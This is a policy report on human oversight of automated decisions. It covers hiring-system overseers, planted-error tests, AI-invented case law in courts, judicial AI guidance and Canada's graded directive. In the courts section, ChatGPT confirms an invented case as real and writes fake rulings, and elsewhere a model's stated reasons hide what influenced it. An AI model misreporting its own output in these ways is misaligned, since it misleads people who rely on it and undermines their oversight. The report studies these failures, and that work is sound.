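- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could override the system whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

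On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. This gives overseers some protection from being scapegoated, since an employer cannot fairly blame an overseer if it gave that person neither the relevant records nor the power to act on them.

The conditions are hard to apply because an overseer needs "sufficient" power and knowledge, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much is sufficient. They defend the vagueness by arguing that overseeing a factory robot requires different powers from overseeing an admissions tool. That is reasonable, but it means an employer can't confirm that an overseer knows enough from her job description alone and has to see how she performs.

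Employers may overlook the condition about intentions, since it depends partly on whether the job is bearable. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline grades or on the AI's known weaknesses. They also wanted to know exactly what they were responsible for.

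Requiring overseers to explain their decisions can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who must file a report after each override may let a bad output stand if they doubt they can explain their objection well.

### The template applied to hiring

Gaube and colleagues also produced a template in which an organisation describes each layer and each step of the cycle. They completed it for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis.

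In the hiring example, applicants record videos answering questions. The software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on 1,000 earlier applicants rates each person's fit for the job from 0 to 100%. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an interview, but may ignore them. The main known weakness is that poor sound causes transcription mistakes, especially when the applicant's first language is not English, and these mistakes can lower the score.

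| Kind of oversight | Overseer | What they monitor | How they can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality, transcription errors and accents in each video | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Technical benchmarks and differences in scores between groups | Warn the others or stop the scoring |
| Compliance | Compliance officers | Whether the problems that others report are really unfair | Warn the others, stop the scoring or suggest a solution |

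Completing the form revealed a risk that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other (diffusion of responsibility). Gaube and colleagues do not say which two, but the technician and the compliance officers are an obvious pair, since both can stop the scoring and the form leaves that decision to their training and discretion.

Suppose an update lowers the scores of non-native speakers by ten points. The technician reports this and waits for the compliance officers to decide whether it is unfair, while the compliance officers wait for the technician to find the cause. Meanwhile, the hiring manager goes on rejecting people. The employer could prevent this by having the technician stop the scoring whenever the gap between native and non-native speakers' scores grows by more than, say, five points, and letting the compliance officers decide when to restart it. The air traffic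 control example also lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and their supervisors as a risk.

The completed form has at least two other weaknesses. The hiring manager has to fill posts quickly but, as the real-time overseer, also ought to slow down when a score looks doubtful. Sterz and colleagues warn about such role conflicts. The manager also relies on a tool that monitors the word error rate of each transcript. Calculating that rate normally requires a correct transcript for comparison, which nobody has for a new interview, so the tool could probably only estimate it.

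The four examples suggest that people can use the template to find gaps in their plans, but they do not show that it reduces harm. Teams of the paper's own authors wrote the examples and did not compare errors or complaints in organisations with and without the template. An employer could complete every line of the template and still give its hiring manager 200 videos a day to review. Several of the same researchers helped to organise a workshop in April 2026, whose organisers write in *AI CHAOS!* (Khadar, Cecil and colleagues, 2026) that well-defined methods for putting oversight into practice are still lacking.

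### Checklists and empirical tests

A regulator would still have to find out whether the hiring manager's oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do this. The paper was the first result of an initiative by about 50 experts from German federal organisations, universities and civil society, according to CERTAIN's *Executive Board Member Kevin Baum co-publishes research paper on Human Oversight*.

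The simpler way to test oversight is with a checklist. An auditor might confirm that the overseer has been told about her tendency to trust the system too much, has had adequate training, and has a stop button. This is quick and cheap, but an overseer can meet all three conditions and never catch an error. A longer list doesn't solve the problem, because the skills and working conditions it could cover have no natural end.

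The alternative is an empirical test in which overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly. Researchers can also compare two arrangements, such as two kinds of explanation, to see which helps more. Such tests need people trained in psychology or human-computer interaction, and a result from one workplace may not apply to another. It is also unclear whether a company should repeat the test after every software update or change of staff.

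These costs could be too high for small companies. But Langer, Lazar and Baum also point out that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

They suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by running a test when a checklist result is unclear. That is probably the wrong trigger. A trained manager with a stop button and 200 videos a day would clearly pass the sample checklist. It would make more sense to require empirical tests wherever a missed error would do serious harm, whatever the checklist result.

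The EU's standard on human oversight may settle part of this. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Germany's standards body, lists a draft as open for public comment until 7 October 2026. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists separate international guidance on the same subject, which was open for comment until February.

### Questions for a recruitment system

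Researchers and bank staff in Italy have published a much longer checklist. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, turned the AI Act's requirements for providers into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. They had in mind a system in which another company's language model reads CVs, scores applicants and draws up a shortlist for a recruiter. About 40 of the questions concern human oversight, including these:

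- Does a person check the system after each critical step, or only at the end?
- If several people oversee one case, "how are divergent assessments handled?"
- When should the recruiter not use the system at all?
- "How are override or reversal actions logged and traced?"
- If a malfunction stops the system, what happens to the applicants it has already processed?

These questions are better than the short sample checklist because most of them require a description instead of a tick. To answer the last one properly, an employer would have to plan for reopening rejected applications, which is probably the closest a recruitment system can get to a safe state. The question about divergent assessments might also have drawn attention to the confusion between overseers in the hiring example.

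Yet none of the roughly 40 questions covers the share of the system's errors that recruiters catch, so a provider could answer them all at length without knowing this figure. Punzi and colleagues have not yet tested the checklist in real recruitment.

Some of the other questions may be impossible to answer, because the company that makes the language model can keep many details confidential, even from the provider that builds the model into a recruitment system. That provider is still responsible for showing that the system complies with the Act. Testing the overseers empirically avoids part of this difficulty, because it requires only applications, scores and the recruiters' decisions.

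### Planting known errors

Airports have run tests of this kind for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of passengers' bags. The software records whether the security officer notices, and the officer gets feedback. At one European airport, officers caught 88% of these planted threats. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

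The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, suggests something similar for people who review AI decisions. Its *Human review* proposes "mystery shopping" exercises that use deliberately misleading information. The ICO also expects organisations to write down the sample size, target accuracy and acceptable margin of error for their tests.

An employer could test the hiring manager in four steps:

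1. Choose 400 past applicants on whom two experienced recruiters, working separately, agree.
2. Give 40 of them a wrong score of a kind the system really produces, such as a low score caused by a garbled transcript. Give the other 360 scores that match the recruiters' assessment.
3. Mix them into the manager's normal work over several weeks, and take them out again before anyone sends invitations. The manager knows that tests take place, but not which applicants belong to them.
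4. Count how many of the 40 wrong scores the manager corrects, and how many of the 360 right ones the manager wrongly overrides.

Suppose the manager corrects 26 of the 40 wrong scores (65%) and overrides 18 of the 360 right ones (5%). Whether this helps applicants depends on how often the system makes mistakes in ordinary use, which the test does not measure, so the employer has to measure that separately. If 10% of the system's scores are wrong, a manager who catches 65% of them can override up to 7.2% of the right ones before making the results worse, so this manager improves them. If only 5% are wrong, the limit is 3.4%, and the same manager does more harm than good.

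Forty planted errors is also a small sample. With 26 caught, the manager's true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, and halving that range would take around 160 planted errors. Small samples are a particular problem when the employer compares groups. If the manager catches 16 of 20 errors affecting native speakers but only 10 of 20 affecting other applicants, the difference could be due to chance or to a serious failing.

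The planted errors must also look real. When 51 airport officers rated 600 test images, they judged about a third to be badly inserted or to show an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for images of loose items in trays and 8% for images of bags. Officers who learn to recognise the fakes could score well and still miss a real bomb. Likewise, a hiring manager would easily spot a planted score of 3% for an obviously excellent applicant, but could still miss a real error.

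Planting errors makes them more common than usual, which tends to keep people alert, so a manager may catch more errors during the test than in an ordinary month. Airports use this effect by planting fake threats all the time, and an employer could do the same with errors.

Some errors are hard to plant because people disagree about the right answer. Langer, Lazar and Baum note that fairness has several definitions that cannot all be satisfied at once, as the dispute over COMPAS showed. The test can show whether a manager notices a garbled transcript, but not whether a recorded video is a fair way to judge a job applicant.

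The employer should test the other overseers too. It could feed the technician's dashboard a simulated ten-point fall in one group's scores and measure how long somebody takes to stop the scoring. The seminar's evaluation group proposed measures including time to resolution and the system's performance with and without oversight. A long delay would suggest that the technician and the compliance officers do leave such problems to each other.

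## Generative AI in courts

Lawyers and judges often have to catch errors made by generative AI, software that writes text in response to a request. It sometimes produces a hallucination, such as an invented court ruling complete with parties, judges and quotations. Whoever signs the document is supposed to notice it. People miss invented cases in large numbers, although these should be easier to spot than a misread knee scan because anyone with access to a legal database can look them up.

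### Invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in New York, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee during a flight. His lawyers filed a brief that relied on cases ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered that it was. When the judge demanded copies of the rulings, the lawyers filed texts that ChatGPT had written too. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 on 22 June 2023. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database of such decisions, lists ten instances of fabricated case law in *Mata v. Avianca*.

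The High Court in London dealt with two similar cases together in June 2025. In *Ayinde*, a barrister cited five non-existent cases in a homeless man's claim against Haringey council. In *Al-Haroun*, an £89 million claim against a bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it, even when someone else did the research. It referred the lawyers to their regulators. It thought more guidance alone would not be enough, and told the heads of law firms and barristers' chambers to take practical steps.

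At the end of 2025, Charlotin's database held an estimated 712 decisions from around the world, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026). That is about five additions a day, although some may be older decisions that Charlotin found late. The count excludes invented cases that nobody noticed. It is also not a measure of whether AI tools are getting worse or better, because far more people now use them to write filings.

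### When the judge's office makes the mistake

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been part of the case, quoted four phrases that are not in the law, and cited statements from four people who do not appear in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order with one that still cited a case that does not exist.

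Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a securities case the same month. An intern had used ChatGPT for legal research. Senator Chuck Grassley asked both judges for an explanation, and their replies became public in October (Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025)). Both wrote that staff had published an early draft before the usual reviews. Wingate (2025) called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

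A skipped review explains the first Mississippi order but not the replacement, which Wingate's office issued when it already knew the first was unreliable. In both courts, a party's lawyers found the errors. Neals's ruling had been public for about three weeks when its errors were found.

Neals (2025) responded by putting his ban on generative AI into writing. The intern had already broken his spoken ban and the law school's rules, so a written ban probably would not have prevented the mistake. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff must print each cited case from the Westlaw database and attach it. This is a better remedy because it leaves a record colleagues can inspect. But it would not have caught the 11 extra plaintiffs, since they were false facts about the case, not false precedents. Someone would have had to compare the draft with the court's file to catch them.

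On 22 October 2026 the federal appeals court for the region cancelled the longer-lasting injunction that Wingate later issued and ordered a different judge to take over. The court cited the fabrications and what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. It did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanctions. The state can enforce the law again while the case continues (Arrington, 2026, *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*). The teachers and students who sued therefore bear much of the harm from a mistake made in the judge's office.

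Clients can suffer in the same way from their lawyers' mistakes. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a federal judge in New York imposed case-ending sanctions over a lawyer's false citations.

### Where the duty to verify fails

The duty to verify is a form of human oversight by lawyers and judges. Most of them meet the conditions that researchers set for an effective overseer, because they can look up a citation, they can delete it, and they have good reason to avoid a public reprimand. Their oversight fails mainly because they skip the check or leave it to someone else. The lawyer in *Mata* checked his citations by asking the system that had made the error. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* relied on his client for legal research that the client should have been able to leave to him.

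Checking a sample of citations is not much use. If one of 20 citations in a brief is invented, a lawyer who looks up five at random will miss it three times out of four.

A case can also exist and still not support the argument. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Checking accuracy takes much longer than checking existence, because the lawyer has to read the case. It is also the more important check with specialised legal research tools, which search a real database before they answer. Magesh and colleagues tested these tools in 2024 and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. The study counted an answer as a hallucination if it cited a real source that did not support it. Current versions may do better.

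Neither check reveals a relevant case that the tool left out. The opposing lawyers may point it out, as they caught the errors in Mississippi and New Jersey. This safeguard is weaker when the other side has no lawyer, and perhaps also when that side uses AI. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases* (Amir, 2026) reports that a judge removed lawyers after finding that both sides had used AI to argue.

### Why a judge must give reasons

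Whether a judge may let AI write a ruling is a separate question from whether its citations have been checked. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights has long held that a fair hearing requires courts to give reasons, although Article 6 does not mention them. In *Hadjianastassiou v. Greece* (1992), it held that courts must state the grounds for their decisions clearly enough for a person to use a right of appeal.

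A court does not have to answer every argument, but it must answer one that could decide the case. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), a tenant had argued that his landlord sued too late. The Spanish appeal court violated Article 6 by ruling for the landlord without mentioning this argument. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Principles for responsible and fair use of AI in courts and tribunals*, an Australian consultation text, describes a court's reasons as a key mechanism for holding judges to account, since they let appeal courts and the public examine a decision.

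A language model could easily write a judgment that appears to meet this standard but doesn't give the judge's actual reason. Suppose a tenant claims that she reported mould to her landlord in March. The judge doesn't believe her because her phone records show no call. He asks a model to draft a judgment dismissing the claim, and it gives a legally acceptable reason, that she failed to prove any damage. The tenant will then appeal about the damage. She will never learn that the judge doubted she had called, or that she could have answered him by showing that she called from work.

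It would be worse if the judge asked the model who should win and adopted its answer. He would have no reasons of his own, and the model's written reasons might omit what influenced it, as they did in the tests with loan applications.

A judge must justify his decision with reasons he actually holds, but he need not record every thought that led to it. Defenders of AI drafting can fairly point out that clerks have drafted judgments for generations, and that judges also work out some of their reasons after making up their minds. But a judge can ask a clerk why a paragraph is there, and the clerk can recall what she was thinking. If he asks a model, it generates a new text, which may be no more accurate than the first. It is safer for the judge to write down his findings and his answer to each decisive argument, let the model improve the wording, and then compare the two versions.

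### Rules written for judges

In 2023 UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, surveyed people who work in justice systems. It found that 44% used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or provided training (UNESCO, 2024). UNESCO released guidelines on 3 December 2025 (IFACCA, *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals*, 2025). They set out 15 principles, with recommendations for courts and individual judges, according to a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure (*Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*).

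The Council of Europe adopted an ethical charter on AI in judicial systems in December 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released. The judiciary of England and Wales has issued guidance on AI to its judges since December 2023. The Victorian Law Reform Commission proposed eight principles for using AI in courts and asked the public whether they were sufficient.

| Rules | What must be disclosed | What must be checked | What is left to the judge |
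|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO | That a court uses AI, and how | Accuracy and security, with records that allow an audit | The decision, which AI may support but not replace |
| Council of Europe | Any processing of a case by AI, so that a party can object and go before a court | The data and earlier rulings behind a result | Whether to follow the result, which never binds the judge |
| England and Wales | Nothing as a rule, though a judge may ask lawyers to confirm their own checks | Anything from an AI tool before the judge relies on it | Legal research and analysis, for which the guidance does not recommend AI |
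| Victoria (proposed) | Enough for an affected person to understand and contest the use of AI | Systems before and after their introduction, and their outputs | Discretion, unless the judge understands exactly how the tool produces its results |

They disagree most about disclosure. The English guidance treats AI use as preparatory work, which judges have never had to describe. That is sensible when a judge uses AI to summarise a long document she has also read, but less so when AI has drafted the reasons, because the parties cannot tell which passages need checking. The parties in Mississippi could see that something had gone wrong, but Wingate confirmed the use of Perplexity only after a senator asked. A general notice that a court "may use AI" would hardly have helped them, but a note identifying the AI-drafted passages might have.

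The Victorian proposal has the most useful test for what to leave to the judge. The Commission accepts that staff need not understand a tool if they can verify its results, as when they check a transcript against the recording. But a judge who uses AI to help exercise discretion, for example in weighing a defendant's risk of reoffending, cannot verify the result in this way, so the Commission thinks it essential that the judge understand exactly how the tool produced it. Read literally, this would rule out every current language model for this purpose, since not even their developers have that understanding. Some judges would probably welcome such a limit, but the Commission should state it openly.

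The Commission also points out that judges must be independent of government and private companies, either of which could influence judgments by designing or approving the tools that judges use. This problem, which banks and employers do not have, makes outside audits harder to arrange for courts, although the EU has decided to treat many judicial tools as high-risk.

American federal judges have had only interim guidance, dated July 2025, which Neals quotes as allowing "use of and experimentation with AI tools". Individual judges decide what it doesn't cover. Neals's ban dismayed supporters of the technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), and other judges and law professors argued that courts had more to gain by embracing it.

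### Proposed Rule 707

These rules do not settle what happens when a party offers an AI system's output as evidence. In American federal courts, an expert witness must satisfy Rule 702, which requires sufficient data and reliable methods, and the other side can cross-examine the expert. When a police officer presents a facial recognition match after having merely "pressed the button", the other side cannot cross-examine the software that produced it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that Rule 702 also does not clearly apply to such a witness.

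Furman's committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap by applying Rule 702's standards to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026 (Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*). The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. Most commenters found the term "machine-generated" too broad. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Some commenters wanted to wait until a problem appeared, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that one already had, especially in criminal cases.

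In May 2026 the committee revised the draft to cover only artificial intelligence. The party offering the evidence would have to give notice and would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. A court could accept other proof of reliability in "exceptional circumstances". This would make an explanation a normal condition for using AI output at trial, which is more than most of the rules for judges require. However, an expert on a complex model may know its error rate much better than its inner workings, so courts may come to accept test results instead of an explanation.

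Rule 707 is still a proposal. In May 2026 the committee did not recommend adopting it, and the committee that oversees it agreed in June. Further study was to include an October symposium on whether the rule is needed (LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*). Adoption looks unlikely, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules. The rule would not have helped Eric Loomis even if it had been in force, because the federal rules of evidence do not bind state courts and mostly do not apply at sentencing.

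### Testing legal tools

To find out whether a tool is reliable, a court or law firm needs to test it on legal work. AdSoLve, a British research project on the limitations of language models, held a workshop on this in July 2025. Several speakers thought academic tests had too little to do with the work lawyers do. The project is building a platform where organisations can put together tests for their own needs.

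Tara Waters presented the most concrete results, from the Vals Legal AI Report. Ten American law firms supplied test material for seven tasks, and a legal services company provided lawyers for comparison. According to AdSoLve, AI tools were faster than the lawyers and better at analysing, summarising and answering questions about documents. The lawyers were better at marking up contracts and at research in a database of company filings.

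The comparison may overstate how well the tools perform. Their makers chose which tasks to enter, and presumably avoided those where they expected to do badly. A language model also did most of the grading, and people checked some of the answers it had scored at zero, which would catch scores that were too low but not ones that were too high. However, the tools have improved since. In a follow-up that Vals published in October 2025, AI tools also did somewhat better than lawyers at legal research.

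John Craske of the law firm CMS told the workshop that AI makes different mistakes from people. Lawyers and AI could therefore be more accurate together, as doctors and AI were with the knee scans, provided lawyers recognise the unfamiliar mistakes. Researchers presented a method that checks whether each step in a model's reasoning follows from the one before. This could expose a badly argued draft judgment, but even if the argument is valid, the model may have reached its answer another way.

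In *A Risk-based Approach to Trustworthy AI Systems for Judicial Procedures*, Mollaeefar, Marchesini and colleagues propose a way for judges to assess an AI tool's risks themselves. A partly automated process combines a judge's answers about the tool with technical information, then suggests how to reduce the risks. The technical information includes ratings of high, moderate or low for each type of algorithm. Systems built on fixed rules rate high for explainability and accountability but moderate for accuracy. Neural networks, the type behind language models, rate high for accuracy and low for the other two. Fairness and privacy are not rated because they depend mostly on the data.

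This could help a judge who does not know what to ask a supplier. But the judge can learn little about a particular product from ratings by type, because two research tools built on neural networks may invent cases at very different rates. The judge's answers are not a reliable substitute for a test. The researchers treat trustworthiness as depending largely on how users perceive a system, but a judge misled by a tool may be as unaware of it as the knee clinicians were. The process would be more informative if the judge first tried the tool on twenty finished cases and counted its errors.

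### Wider access or stricter limits

The argument for wider use is strongest for people who cannot afford a lawyer, because for many of them the alternative to an AI tool is no advice. Suppose a lawyer would give 95 out of 100 tenants the right deadline for an appeal, an AI tool would give it to 80, and only 50 would find it themselves. The tool is less accurate than the lawyer, but tenants without a lawyer are much better off using it than getting no help. Martha de la Roche of the Access to Justice Foundation, a charity, told the AdSoLve workshop that better case management tools could help 100,000 more people get support.

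The same people are the least able to notice when the tool is wrong. De la Roche worried particularly about housing, immigration and family law, where an error can make someone lose a home or contact with a child. An adviser could check the answers, but these organisations are short of advisers' time. Other speakers feared a two-tier system in which only some people have access to good tools. Invented cases also take up judges' time, so everyone else waits longer, and judges complain that these cases distract from the merits.

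AI can also make courts faster. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that AI-assisted tools increased case processing in Argentina by nearly 300%. The figure does not measure whether those cases were decided correctly.

The evidence on accuracy supports wider use of AI tools for summaries, transcripts and questions about a document, because the tools do these tasks well and a person can check the results against the source. It gives much less support for letting a model decide a disputed case, because there is often no agreed answer to test the model against. Even a correct decision would leave the losing party without a judge's reasons. A judge can also always decide the case herself, whereas a tenant without a lawyer may have no competent alternative to an AI tool. Rules can therefore strictly limit judges' use of AI while being generous about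 its use for legal advice and office work.

Courts could also take over the easiest part of checking citations, which is confirming that the cited cases exist. Charlotin has already built an automated reference checker. A court that ran one on every filing, and on its own drafts, could flag a non-existent case within minutes, including for people without access to a legal database. Lawyers and clerks would still have to read the cases that do exist.

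## Canada's graded rules for automated government decisions

The rules for courts mostly leave judges to decide how much care each tool needs. Canada's federal government instead scores each of its automated decision systems, and a higher score brings stricter duties. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee in charge of government administration, launched its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in March 2019. New systems have had to comply since April 2020, and the board last amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

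### Which decisions the directive covers

The directive covers decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether they get a permit, a benefit, entry to Canada or a job in the public service. It applies when a system replaces or assists human judgment at any stage, even if an officer makes the final decision. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as scoring applicants, summarising a file for an officer and screening CVs. The directive does not cover software that rejects everyone under 18 if a regulation sets that age limit, because applying the limit takes no judgment. It does cover pilots once their outputs affect real people.

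The directive also covers systems that do not use AI. The guide includes data matching shown to an officer, so the directive would apply to a comparison of benefit claims with flight records like HMRC's. The EU AI Act probably would not cover it. But the Canada Revenue Agency, which pays the country's child benefit and is HMRC's closest Canadian counterpart, is exempt under the law that created it, so it could run the same comparison without following the directive. The directive applies to about 97 federal institutions and also excludes the armed forces and national security systems.

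Older systems have to comply only after a significant modification. Retraining a model does not count as one unless it significantly changes what the system can do. European regulators may still have to decide whether retraining counts for old credit-scoring models.

### From answers to a score

A department completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when it starts designing a system and again before launch, and then publishes the final results. The assessment produces a numerical score as well as a written description, whereas the EU's fundamental rights assessment produces only a description. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, answers to 65 questions about risk add up to a raw impact score of at most 169, and answers to 41 questions about safeguards add up to a mitigation score of at most 77.

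Imagine a system that assesses applications for a rent supplement. Its scores here are invented, but the maximum scores are the real ones.

| Risk area | Maximum score | Rent supplement system |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 10 |
| System | 17 | 9 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 8 | 6 |
| Impact | 52 | 34 |
| Data | 55 | 28 |
| Raw impact score | 169 | 96 |

The department converts the score into a percentage of the maximum. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high), and above 75% is Level IV (very high). The rent supplement system scored 96 of 169 points, or 57%, which is Level III.

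If the safeguards earn at least 80% of the available points (62 of 77), the department deducts 15% from the raw score. A mitigation score of 63 lowers the system's score from 96 to 81.6, or 48%, which moves it from Level III to Level II. The system would stay at Level III with a mitigation score of 61.

Those two points matter because a person has to make the final decision at Level III, while at Level II the system can refuse an application by itself. Some credit for safeguards is reasonable, since a good appeal process does reduce harm, but a department can miss 15 of the 77 points and still get the deduction. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) lists logging overrides and training staff about automation bias among the safeguards. A department could perhaps skip both and still qualify for the lower level, where it may not need a human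 decision-maker.

The weights are also odd. Data can add more points than impact can. A system with the maximum score for decision and impact and zero in the other areas would get 60 points, or 36%, which puts it in Level II. No real system would score like that, but the weights mean that severe consequences alone are never enough to require a human decision. The questions on whether the algorithm is a trade secret or hard to explain count for even less, since they belong to an area worth at most 15 points, less than 9% of the total.

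### What each level requires

The table shows the main requirements in the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. After the 2025 amendments, the kind of peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the level.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | The same, plus a published description of the system | As Level III |
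| Explanation | A general one, published | An individual one with every refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Human involvement | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person makes the final decision and can intervene at set points | As Level III |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert, or an article in a peer-reviewed journal | As Level II | At least two experts, or an article |
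| Approval | None | None | The department's highest official | The Treasury Board |

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft of the amendments, would have tightened the rules for the lower levels. Even a Level I system would have needed a notice, a senior official's approval, and staff able to override it. At Levels III and IV, people would have had to review outputs for accuracy and appropriateness. Departments would also have had to record complaints and overrides and use them to correct problems. The final text differs in places, including some section numbers, so the draft is a better guide to what the government wanted than to what departments must do today.

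Someone who is refused a benefit gets the explanation without having to request it, a clear advantage over Article 15 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act. According to the immigration department, IRCC (2023), the explanation must include the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output, and a justification of the decision with the main factors behind it.

This requirement does not distinguish explanation from justification, so a department's letter could cite the applicant's income to justify refusing the rent supplement without revealing that three recent moves had lowered her score. The 2024 draft was somewhat better because it also required departments to tell her how officers had used the system's output.

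### A published assessment

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* place a tool that helps manage the workload of Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit, in Level I, with a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The department probably used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which had a maximum raw score of 126 and a maximum mitigation score of 46. On that scale, the Employment Insurance tool scored 24%, and three more points would have moved it to Level II.

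At Level I the department did not have to notify claimants, arrange a peer review or involve a person in each decision. The department did describe some oversight, in which an officer goes ahead with the recalculation if a client asks about their file, and a separate branch reviews contentious issues that claimants have not declared. But claimants who have never heard of the tool have little reason to ask, so the first safeguard works best for those who already suspect a mistake.

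A published assessment also need not show whether the oversight works. Even the longer 2025 questionnaire has no question about the share of errors that officers catch. It includes questions about whether the department logs overrides and monitors performance, but the department can answer yes to both without publishing any results.

Immigration tools have a more protective design. For work permit extensions, software can approve an applicant's eligibility in routine cases, and an officer then decides whether the person is still admissible to Canada. IRCC's *Automation tools to improve processing for work permit extensions and PGWPs* explains that officers can still approve applications that the software did not. An error by the software is therefore more likely to delay an application than to cause a refusal. The officer makes the final decision, as Level III would require, but mainly examines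 admissibility, and so may never notice if the software wrongly finds someone eligible.

### Who checks the score?

The Treasury Board team that runs the questionnaire calls it a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group. Departments' compliance is hard to measure because a compliance rate depends on how many systems should have an assessment, and many of the 97 or so institutions may have no system that the directive covers.

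The government has begun to fill this gap with a public register of its AI systems. It compiled the first version from existing sources, including published assessments, access to information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. Since it had to draw on its own replies to Parliament, it probably had no complete list of systems that it could use to spot missing assessments. Departments still publish assessments, and the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* shows 2025 releases for facial recognition in the passport programme and for study permit extensions.

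The number of assessments is weak evidence of their accuracy, because the department that wants the system also answers the questions. Its staff decide whether the effect on someone's finances is "moderate" or "high", and they have an obvious incentive to choose "moderate". The instructions make this worse by requiring departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is suitably strict for questions about safeguards, since a department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm. But it also means that a department that has not investigated a danger may receive a lower risk score than one that has found it.

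A peer reviewer might notice a score that is too low, but Level I systems need no peer review. A department that underrates its system enough to place it in Level I therefore avoids the expert review that could have corrected the score. Reviewers may also work for the same government. Data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, wrote IRCC's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. They may well have been competent and frank, but an applicant would have more reason to trust a reviewer from outside government.

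The Treasury Board could fix much of this cheaply by having someone else rescore a random sample of Level I assessments each year. Outside auditors could also test the systems themselves.

### California, South Korea and Colorado

Canada's 2023 directive required a person to make the final decision in serious cases but did not define how closely that person had to examine it. California's privacy regulations do. They apply to businesses, not government agencies, and cover significant decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. A person counts as involved only if they:

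- know how to interpret the system's output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

HMRC's temporary staff would probably have failed the second condition, because they suspended payments without searching the payroll records. Polish employment advisers whose managers banned overrides would have failed the third. The test identifies two of the most common kinds of empty oversight, but a reviewer could meet all three conditions and still miss most errors.

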